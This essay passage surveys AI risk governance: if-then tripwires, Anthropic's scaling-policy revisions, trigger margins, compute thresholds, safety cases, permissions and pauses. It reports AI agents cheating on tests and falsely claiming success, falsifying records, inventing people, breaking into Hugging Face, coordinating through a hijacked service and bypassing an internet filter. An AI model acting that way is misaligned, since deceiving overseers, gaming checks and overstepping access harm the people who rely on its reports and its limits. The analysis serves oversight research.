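An AI system probably can't list every strategy that a smarter system might use, and current models handle impossible requests badly. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 percent of the time. A model asked for such a list might similarly give an incomplete one and call it complete. The automated researchers cheated much less often. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by an agent that resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score by chance. But they add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

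Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues more hopefully that the first AI systems people rely on need not be perfect if they work on improving their own alignment and judgement, because later steps would then be safer. In the ten-step chain, if the risk of failure began at 5 percent and halved at each step, the chance of success would rise from 60 percent to about 90 percent. If the risk instead rose by one percentage point at each step, because more capable systems are harder to check, the chance of success would fall to about 37 percent. Nobody yet knows whether the risk would fall or rise.

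### Searching beyond the categories people supply

Chen and colleagues chose the ten problems, and their agents had scores to improve. The researchers acknowledge that the agents would have nothing to work towards on an unknown problem, because there would be no test to measure it. An AI system could write its own list of problems, but it might stay close to what people have already published. When the agents worked on flattery, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from earlier research.

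People can steer a search toward more original ideas. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently new. The winning methods were rated more original than the human proposals. In open-ended audits, one worked much better than the method from the ordinary search and the other worked worse. These were new solutions to known problems, but developers could use the same technique to search for new hazards. They would still face the problem of recognition, because they would need a way to tell a real hazard from a merely odd idea.

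Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on the history of AI systems. It would see what people knew about one generation of models and try to predict the failures of the next. To test its foresight, researchers could, for example, give it only information from before May 2026 and see whether it predicted that OpenAI's agents would use a software service as a message board. A good score would justify some confidence in its predictions about the next generation, but much less in its predictions about a system several generations ahead. The forecaster could also learn only from failures that somebody had noticed.

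## Can triggers be set while the hazards are still foreseeable?

Foreseeing hazards only one generation of AI systems ahead might still be enough if developers always decide how to handle the next generation before they build it. Several companies have tried roughly this approach since 2023. Their if-then commitments cover the dangers that seem near and leave more distant generations for later.

The approach responds to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. For example, Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car had thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people discover the harm, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing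 it is slow and expensive.

With an if-then commitment, a developer promises safeguards early, when promising is easy, and pays for them only if evidence shows they are needed. But someone still has to identify the right danger in advance. If the royal commission had promised strict rules if the dust became unbearable, Britain would have been no better prepared for smog.

### From a threat to a test

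In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky asks how to test whether a model can guide an amateur through making a weapon. Ideally, testers would give one group of amateurs a laboratory and the model, give another group only a laboratory, and see who produced a working weapon.

Since nobody can run that experiment, he suggests approximations. Amateurs could attempt equally difficult work with a harmless microbe. Or a human expert could stand in for a future AI model and advise amateurs by text message. The messages would show where the amateurs get stuck, and testers could turn those steps into questions for real models. These approximations are easier to run than the ideal experiment, but their results are harder to interpret. For example, a model that answers simple biology questions correctly may not be a good adviser.

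Tests can also err in either direction. Testers who prompt a model badly may miss an ability it has, and a model that has memorised the answers may seem more able than it is. Karnofsky therefore proposes leaving a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest a dangerous ability is near.

He thinks people who disagree about AI can still agree on such a commitment. Someone who expects the ability next year will expect strong safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than the tests.

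### Six tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six abilities that might deserve a commitment:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction;
- helping a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, much more effective for the money;
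- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws;
- automating research on AI itself, or greatly speeding it up.

An ability qualified only if it might appear fairly soon, would need difficult safeguards, and without them would create a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Karnofsky gives fraud as an example of what the damage test can exclude, because banks might respond to early cases quickly enough to prevent the worst losses.

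A trigger based on an ability can cover a hazard that nobody has foreseen in detail. Nobody predicted that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about an automated scorer. But a trigger for hacking skill doesn't depend on the attacker's motive or target, so the developer only has to foresee which skill the attack would need.

But Karnofsky mostly considers abilities that at least some humans have, because he wants to avoid entirely speculative scenarios in which AI models can affect the world in arbitrary ways. This is a sensible way to keep the list short, but it leaves out most of what worries Yudkowsky, whose argument is about strategies no human would think of. The last tripwire, automated AI research, partly makes up for this. Karnofsky treats it as an early warning for research abilities in many other fields, so it could prompt precautions before anyone knew which new abilities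 would follow.

For each tripwire, Karnofsky also wants a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that people could run in practice. A limit eval for weapons might test whether the model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but testers would have no harder test to settle the question. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

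He admitted that if-then commitments suit some risks badly. Harm that builds up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and people may do better to watch for it and react. He also didn't expect voluntary promises to keep companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities", and thought regulation would eventually have to replace such promises. In the meantime, he suggested that a company could include an escape clause releasing it from its promise if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it.

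### One safety level ahead

Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy of this kind that September. It sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic pointed out that the comparison is weak because the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, whereas nobody had yet built the systems that the higher AI levels were for.

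Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model would need Level 3 precautions if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic didn't define Level 4, but promised to do so before it first trained a Level 3 model, to define Level 5 before it trained a Level 4 model, and so on. It would pause if its models became too capable for the precautions it had in place.

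With this policy, Anthropic was betting that hazards can be foreseen one step ahead, even if not three, and that the necessary safeguards could be developed. When it announced the policy, it warned that Level 4 might require ways of demonstrating safety that were still unsolved research problems.

Anthropic's early guesses about Level 4 have held up rather well. It expected such a model to make AI the main source of risk in a field such as cyberattacks, to survive and copy itself in the real world, or to massively boost AI research. It also warned that a Level 4 model might hide its abilities from testers, and that it could be hard to predict what "a large collection of models working together" could do. Almost three years later, OpenAI's agents worked together through their improvised message board.

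### How large a margin does a trigger need?

Anthropic planned to test its models whenever their "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that an equally good model would have needed under older training methods. The company aimed to set its triggers at a sixth of the effective compute level that worried it.

Suppose the dangerous level is 600 units, so the trigger is at 100. A model that measures 99 passes. By the next test it may have grown to 396, which sets off the trigger but is still below 600. If Anthropic had put the trigger at 600, a model could have passed at 599 and reached nearly 2,400 before the next test.

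METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. Recent estimates suggest that horizons double about every four months. If developers test every six months, horizons can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. A trigger has to allow for this growth and for the time the developer needs to build safeguards after it goes off.

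The table assumes, purely for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches 40 hours, about a working week.

| Delay that the margin has to cover | Growth in that time | Where to put the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Six months between tests | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| The same, plus six months to build safeguards | 8 times | 5 hours |
| The same, plus a year to build safeguards | 23 times | 1.8 hours |

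A developer who needs a year to prepare therefore has to act on models with less than a twentieth of the dangerous horizon. This is hard to sustain inside a company, because staff would spend a year and a half on expensive work prompted by models that were not yet dangerous, and colleagues could reasonably ask whether the danger was real. One answer is to use two triggers, a low one that starts preparations and a higher one that stops development until the preparations are complete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions something similar for automated research, where earlier thresholds would call for less demanding measures.

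A fixed margin also lasts for less time when progress speeds up. In an example from the same policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so a sixfold margin lasts nearly ten months. If AI systems doubled the pace of AI research, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the margin would last less than five months. The developer would therefore have the least time to respond to AI's ability to speed up AI research, which Karnofsky listed as an early warning for other abilities.

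These calculations assume that danger rises smoothly with the measured ability. But a modest improvement in skill can sometimes turn almost certain failure into probable success, as with the 20-step plan, and then even a large margin may be too small.

### Tests at the end of their range

By May 2026, METR could no longer measure the best models properly. It estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and cautioned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The 14-hour trigger in the table would have been just within the range METR could measure. A 30-hour trigger would have been useless, since METR couldn't have distinguished a 20-hour model from a 100-hour one.

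OpenAI's cyber triggers show how little time a developer may have between capability levels. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level. The gap of about seven months left time for one six-monthly test, or at most two. The true gap may have been shorter, because OpenAI applied the "High" label as a precaution and its models may not have reached that level until later.

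The trigger did have some effect. OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. The public version released in September refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI had named the hazard years earlier and acted before it was certain, much as Karnofsky recommends when tests can't settle a question.

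Biological tests had a different problem. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its Level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model wouldn't help amateurs make weapons. Nine months later, after further research, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, concluded that he had been wrong to expect models to cross a single, visible line. There was a wide grey zone in which a company could show neither that its model was safe nor that it was dangerous.

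A company can still act on inconclusive evidence, as Anthropic did, but without proof it will find it much harder to persuade a government or a competitor to do the same.

Testing can also cause the harm that the trigger is supposed to prevent. The break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened during security tests. A promise to add safeguards after a model fails a test does not protect outsiders while the test is running.

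### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic gave up parts of its original design well before the rewrite of 2026. The change log in Anthropic's current policy gives the dates and the reasons:

- **October 2024:** It dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because teams had been testing often at the expense of testing well. It stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because such tests might miss new risks.
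- **March 2025:** It withdrew the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, on the ground that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards.
- **February 2026:** It replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer included the general promise to pause.

Anthropic had a fair reason for withdrawing the step-by-step promise. A model might be an expert in biology but very poor at surviving on its own, so no single level would describe it well. However, Anthropic activated the Level 3 protections less than two months after withdrawing the promise, about when it would have mattered most. By then it had described some more advanced thresholds, although it never clearly defined the Level 4 safeguards.

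The loss of the pause caused the most argument. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on a British government proposal, had called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

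Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a clear lead or when competitors with similar models can make such a case too. Anthropic justifies these conditions by pointing to a collective action problem. If one company stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

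Karnofsky led the rewrite. He thinks the old policy helped make Anthropic's models much harder to trick into giving advice on weapons, because staff across the company knew they had to meet a public goal. But the next level seemed to require security against the most capable governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach that level within two years. He saw no way to build such security in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He also felt pressure to conclude that models were still below the threshold, because concluding otherwise would have been so damaging to the company.

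Outside reviewers were divided about the change, and some changed their minds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that they first reacted rather negatively. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. They later became more favourable, partly because the new policy requires regular risk reports that cover models used only internally. They also preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it was unlikely to keep. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

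Anthropic's old promise to pause always had an exception for extreme emergencies, and the second version of the policy included a broader one in a footnote, for cases in which a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that many readers nevertheless took the pause to be binding, and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

### What the commitments failed to foresee

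The dangers that Anthropic named in 2023, misuse of weapons knowledge and systems that act on their own, were still central in 2026, so the hazards themselves were not the main surprise. But Anthropic misjudged some details. In 2024 it decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself, at the level Anthropic had first specified, didn't justify Level 3 precautions after all.

Version 3.0 also dropped references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were never a formal category. Within months, agents from three organisations had broken into real companies or attacked real people online. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have thought cyber operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and so far none of these incidents has been catastrophic.

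Anthropic was much worse at predicting what the safeguards would cost and what its competitors would do. Someone can correctly predict that a model will be worth stealing without knowing how to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. Karnofsky now thinks the original goals were based on what would make the risk low, with too little attention to what a company could achieve.

Measurement failed more often than foresight. METR ran out of hard enough tasks, and Anthropic's biological research was inconclusive. Anthropic has also struggled to define its trigger for automated research. It revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had to decide, for example, whether the trigger should apply if AI systems sped up research a great deal but other obstacles slowed it down by the same amount. Under the current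 wording, it would not.

A lack of will is harder to prove, because a company that doesn't want to stop can usually describe its reluctance as a problem of measurement. In May 2025, the month it activated Level 3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. Its reason was plausible, since a terrorist is more likely to trick a public model than to recruit an engineer. But the change also made the standard easier to meet, and an outsider can't tell how much that influenced the decision. When reaching a trigger would be very expensive for a company, someone else should probably decide whether a model has reached it.

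### Would the promises of 2020 have stopped anything?

Most companies had no written triggers before late 2023, so they can't have broken any. But one can ask what triggers people would have written in, say, 2020, and whether AI systems have met them since. Some critics of the companies propose that developers should now treat these imagined promises as binding. One obvious promise would be to pause if an AI system deceives people or pretends to share their goals. Under this proposal, the company would stay paused until safety researchers agreed on suitable safeguards and the company had put them in place.

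On a plain reading, AI systems have met that trigger. The falsified records at OpenAI and the invented people in AISI's test were both attempts to deceive. Developers studied these incidents and changed some of their practices, but they didn't pause work on more capable systems to wait for researchers to agree on a remedy. So people can foresee a warning sign and still carry on when it appears.

The exercise is vulnerable to hindsight, though. Anyone writing the promises of 2020 today knows what has happened since and can word them to match. A trigger for deception might also have gone off much too early, because poker programs had already beaten professionals before 2020, partly by bluffing. Whoever wrote the trigger would have needed to distinguish a bluff in a card game from a lie to a supervisor, and it isn't clear that anyone would have drawn the line in the right place.

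Promises that companies have published are better evidence. Under OpenAI's original framework, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, the company could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. In 2026 OpenAI released a model whose cyber ability it called Critical. This may be consistent with the old rule, because the rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and the public version refuses the most dangerous requests. To check, someone would have to know how well those refusals hold up against determined attackers, and decide how to score the version with full cyber abilities that OpenAI gives to a small group of testers.

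## What can safety rules rest on besides a list of hazards?

A promise to act when a known danger appears gives no protection against a danger that nobody considered when writing it. Critics raised this objection as soon as companies began to publish if-then commitments, then called responsible scaling policies. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Paul Christiano, October 2023) defended the policies as a first step towards regulation, and readers argued about unknown dangers in the comments on that post and several others.

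### Who has to prove what?

Christiano thought that very good policies could reduce the risk of catastrophe perhaps tenfold if governments enforced them internationally. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before any catastrophe, and thought Anthropic's first trigger was well over 90 percent likely to go off in time. He told one critic that he worried less about undetected failures than about people who see a danger and still don't manage it. The critic called the tenfold figure "wild" and eventually guessed that the policies would cut the risk by about a fifth.

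ARC Evals, now called METR, had written that people with very different views should be able to agree on commitments conditional on risks. Another critic, commenting under *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, replied that developers can only make commitments conditional on "risks that we notice", which the critic considered clearly inadequate. The critic added that, without a breakthrough in understanding, tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

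A reader of Christiano's post wanted to move the burden of proof to developers. The reader argued that a developer that has fixed every known problem still hasn't shown that its model is safe, just as a student who has practised on the actual exam questions hasn't shown that he knows the subject. A defender of the policies agreed that unknown dangers were a valid concern, but said that nobody can move the burden "by fiat", because companies wouldn't stop until somebody convinced governments that an unknown danger could cause a catastrophe. The reader feared that regulators would then respond only to dangers backed by concrete evidence, and wanted the rules to cover unknown dangers from the start.

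The critic and the defender could both be right, because the critic was talking about who should have to prove safety, and the defender about how to get anyone to accept that burden. Governments sometimes shift the burden to companies, as when they require a drug company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but they have to be persuaded first. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

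Moving the burden of proof also requires deciding how much evidence is enough. One participant wanted strong evidence that no undiscovered problem could cause a catastrophe, and didn't think it was enough for the best available methods to have found none. No drug company could meet that standard, and regulators accept that a rare side effect may appear only after sales begin, because doctors can stop prescribing the drug. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* asked for "multiple 9's of confidence" that a plan wouldn't kill everyone, meaning 99.9 percent or better, but accepted that nobody could give that assurance yet.

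Christiano's standard was lower. He thought regulators did not need a reliable way to classify systems as safe, provided their tests flagged more than 90 percent of unsafe systems. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed systems are dangerous, and a test stops nine of them along with 30 of the 90 harmless ones. Developers would correctly complain that most of the stopped systems were harmless, and one dangerous system would still get through. The critic thought 90 percent was too low, and pointed out that a higher figure would mean longer pauses.

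### What company policies do about unlisted dangers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the written policies of 12 companies in 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their policies concentrated on fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and included no description of how staff would find other risks.

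Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The near-zero scores therefore partly reflect a demanding standard. The reviewers also scored written commitments rather than conduct, so a company that searched hard for new dangers without promising to do so would get no credit for it.

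OpenAI's policy shows how some dangers get left out. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (much worse than without AI), and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring that a risk be measurable is sensible, because a rule can't be triggered by something nobody can measure, but it also means that risks are selected partly by how easy they are to test for. For example, people might gradually lose the ability to check the software that AI systems write for them. This could be serious, but it would be hard to measure and wouldn't be sudden.

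OpenAI keeps a second list for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria, including models that deliberately do badly on tests. It studies these dangers but doesn't attach the same triggers to them. Its original framework, from December 2023, also planned a scorecard with a row for "unknown unknowns". The scorecard OpenAI published for its model GPT-4o in 2024 didn't include that row, and it isn't clear what the row could have contained.

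### Triggers that name no danger

A government can require precautions for any sufficiently large model without first identifying the hazards it poses. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic" risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. To write such a rule, lawmakers only need to expect that larger models will bring surprises.

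Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about thresholds based on computing power. Supporters liked that computing power is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it. Opponents thought that developers could game the thresholds and that they could quickly become ineffective. Most agreed that the thresholds shouldn't be used alone to decide whether a model is unacceptably dangerous, because computing power is a poor proxy for risk.

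A fixed limit on the computing power used in training becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, in two years a model trained with just under the limit will be as capable as one that would have needed about nine times the limit at the start. The limit can also be too strict, since it applies to harmless large models.

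Christiano suggested that governments might instead limit how fast the training compute of the leading models grows, after allowing for better methods. A 64-fold increase takes three years if compute grows fourfold a year, but six if it doubles each year. The slower rate would give people twice as long to notice what each generation does, without having to predict it. This helps only if the dangers show up gradually, because a patient system could hide its abilities for six years instead of three.

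A trigger can also depend on broad ability. One participant in the ARC Evals discussion expected that a system with "that spark of generality" would probably be able to deceive people and hack computers, so testers could look for these obvious danger signs even if they had missed others. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue between Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, one speaker was not very worried about unknown dangers but thought that AI systems might interfere with their own tests. He proposed checking whether a model is *capable* of such interference, which is probably easier than preventing it. If the model is capable of it, developers would have a reason to distrust their other tests, including those for listed dangers.

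### Clauses that leave room for other dangers

A rule can list some dangers and also require companies to look for more. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does both. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others within broad types, such as risks to public health, public security and society as a whole. Their tests must include open-ended ones meant to reveal unexpected behaviour.

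The kind of harm still has to be foreseeable, but only in very general terms. The hypothetical AI system that lawfully traded away two billion dollars of other people's savings fell outside California's definition of a catastrophe, but a company that had signed the European code could at least be asked why it hadn't considered such a case.

A company that had promised to look for unknown hazards might answer that it looked carefully and found none. A regulator can easily check whether a company tested for cyberattacks, but will struggle to show that it should have thought of something else. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, but according to the review of those frameworks, the legal meaning of "violation" is unclear. It would be even harder to prove that a company broke a promise to look for unknown hazards.

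Legislators can also undo an open clause by adding the word "foreseeable". One recommendation discussed under Christiano's post would make developers legally accountable for harms "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". A developer sued over an unlisted harm would argue that nobody could have foreseen it. If the courts followed the rule in the manhole case, that argument would fail whenever the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

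### Making the developer argue for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems now use it too. The method puts the burden of proof on the developer. A participant in the 2023 dispute wrote in *Why do you think RSPs don't put the burden of proof* that a good scaling policy would do this by requiring the company to make a high-quality safety argument before every risky step, but that the arguments made under voluntary policies might not be very good.

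Whether a safety case covers unlisted hazards depends on the type of argument it uses. If a developer only shows that it has dealt with each hazard on a list, the case will miss any hazard the list omits. An argument from inability can also cover unlisted hazards. A model that can't write working programs can't write malicious ones of any kind. This argument fails once the model can program well. The developer might then argue from control, by showing that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model from doing harm even if it tried. That covers plans nobody has imagined only if the developer knows every way the model can affect the outside world. The remaining option is to argue that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, but current methods can't establish this with much confidence.

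Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because the test planes didn't crash. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and often rely on tests that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues would start the case before training and keep revising it until the developer retires the model. They also warn of "paper safety", in which writing the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

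Safety cases are expensive to produce, and a long document can give false confidence. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt objects that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence. A developer who has to argue for a conclusion will tend to look for evidence that supports it. An independent reviewer with the power to reject the case would help, but would need to understand the system about as well as the developer does.

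### Giving agents fewer permissions

A developer who can't list all of an AI agent's possible harmful actions can instead restrict what the agent can access. The agent might be allowed to read files in one folder and download software from one approved source, but need a person's consent for anything else. This is the default deny policy of computer security. Phone apps already work partly this way, since an app needs the user's permission before it can use the camera.

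The developer needs to know what the agent's job requires, which is usually much easier than knowing what could go wrong. An agent that answers questions about a company's holiday policy has no reason to send money or run programs. Being able to do these things, or to start copies of itself, greatly increases the number of things an agent can do.

Any allowlist becomes harder to use as the job becomes more open-ended. If an agent that writes software must ask before it installs a program, searches the web or writes to a stranger, its owner will have to approve requests all day and will probably stop reading them.

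A permission can also allow more than its author intended. OpenAI gave its agents access to a service for installing software, and the agents used it to post messages to each other. To foresee this, a reviewer would have had to check whether agents could write anything there that other agents could read.

### Stopping after a surprise

An if-then commitment normally specifies its trigger in advance, but a rule can also require work to stop whenever something happens that the designers thought impossible. In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in five months, before investigators fully understood the cause.

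The physicist Richard Feynman gave the reasoning behind such a rule after the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986. Hot gas had eroded the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, which the design didn't allow for, but managers were reassured because those flights landed safely. "They are warnings that something is wrong," Feynman wrote of the earlier damage. If equipment behaves unexpectedly, its users don't know how much further it could deviate.

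AI companies stopped some of their work after incidents in 2026. According to Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in August OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

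On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI's large run went ahead, an agent in training got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

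These pauses are evidence that companies can stop for a danger they hadn't written down as a trigger. They also moved the burden of proof a little, because the developer had to find a reason to start again. But OpenAI judged its own reasons, and its first pause didn't prevent another agent from getting around its controls within a month.

Someone using this rule only has to expect a surprise, notice it, and survive it. Developers can notice more surprises by writing down their assumptions, for example that each agent works alone and that none can reach the internet, and stopping whenever one fails. They would have many false alarms, since ordinary bugs break assumptions too. Each false alarm would delay work by a few days, so a company in a race will be tempted to explain exceptions away.

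### Preparing for the damage

Society can also prepare for harm without knowing what will cause it. A hospital's emergency generator works whether a storm, a construction accident or an AI system has cut the power. Offline backups, stocks of protective equipment and factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine also help regardless of the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, want resilience to be the main approach to its catastrophic risks, partly because people disagree so much about what those risks are.

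Planners need to foresee only the kind of harm, and sometimes only which service people would lose. They can also act without AI companies' cooperation and without knowing which company's system caused the harm, which is useful if a dangerous model is stolen or published for anyone to run.

Preparation costs money every year, including years when nothing happens. It also protects only against disruptions up to a certain size. A generator with fuel for three days won't help much in a three-week blackout, and an AI system pursuing a harmful goal could wait for the fuel to run out or attack the deliveries. Recovery can't bring back people who have died, so resilience can't be the only protection against a hazard that might kill everyone.

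### Halting the development of more capable systems

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the most drastic conclusion. They think that if nobody can list the strategies a superhuman system would have, and the first serious failure might be the last, the only safe rule is not to build one. Their book calls for an international ban. Because many chips working together can train a dangerous model, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because these would let people do more with fewer chips.

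People who don't share their certainty can still see the appeal. Karnofsky usually thinks scientific progress is good and worries about it are overblown, but in *We're Not Ready* he treats AI as a big exception because it could transform the world with unprecedented speed. Christiano agreed that a long, global, well-enforced pause, including one on producing some hardware, would reduce the risk more than scaling policies could, but he expected it to be politically difficult and to have major downsides.

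A partial halt might not help at all. Christiano thought that if Western countries stopped large training runs but chip production continued, developers could later catch up faster with more hardware, and some would move to countries with laxer rules. A commenter under his post pointed out that objecting to a badly executed halt is different from declining to support a good one because it seems unlikely.

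A halt requires almost no foresight about hazards, but the appeal to unknown dangers doesn't settle how capable systems can get before development stops. Somebody could have made the same appeal against the much weaker models of 2020, which didn't cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system smarter than humanity is different because nobody could correct a mistake. That answer needs its own evidence about how capable a system would have to be to escape correction. Governments would also have to decide what would end the halt. If they demanded proof that no unknown danger remained, the halt would never end, and people would lose whatever medicines and other benefits the unbuilt systems would have brought.

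### The July break-in under each rule

The attack on Hugging Face shows how differently these rules work, because OpenAI had seen parts of the method beforehand but had not foreseen the attack.

| Rule | What it would have done in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger on computing power | Probably covered the models, but only by requiring scrutiny; it would not have forbidden the test |
| Open clause | Added little, because the European code already names cyberattacks and loss of control |
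| Safety case | Failed on honest review, because agents had already reached the internet in May |
| Narrow permissions | Blocked the message board, if agents could only download from the software service |
| Stop after a surprise | Ended the test on 26–27 June, when agents took over the service |
| Resilience | Limited the damage at Hugging Face, but could not have made the agents return the code they had copied |
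| Halt | Prevented the attack if it had begun before OpenAI trained the models; a later one would also have had to forbid running them |

The two easiest rules to apply in this case are keeping permissions narrow and stopping a test after a surprise. Neither rule required anyone to imagine 700 agents attacking another company to learn about a scorer. The second would have worked only if the on-call team, which in June advised letting the test continue, had lacked the authority to allow that, or if someone outside the team could have overruled it.

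A much more capable system might behave as expected until nobody could stop it, or use a permitted connection in a way that no engineer would recognise. A rule that is easy to apply and effective against the clumsy agents of 2026 could therefore fail without warning against their successors, and its good record until then would make people less willing to adopt anything stronger.
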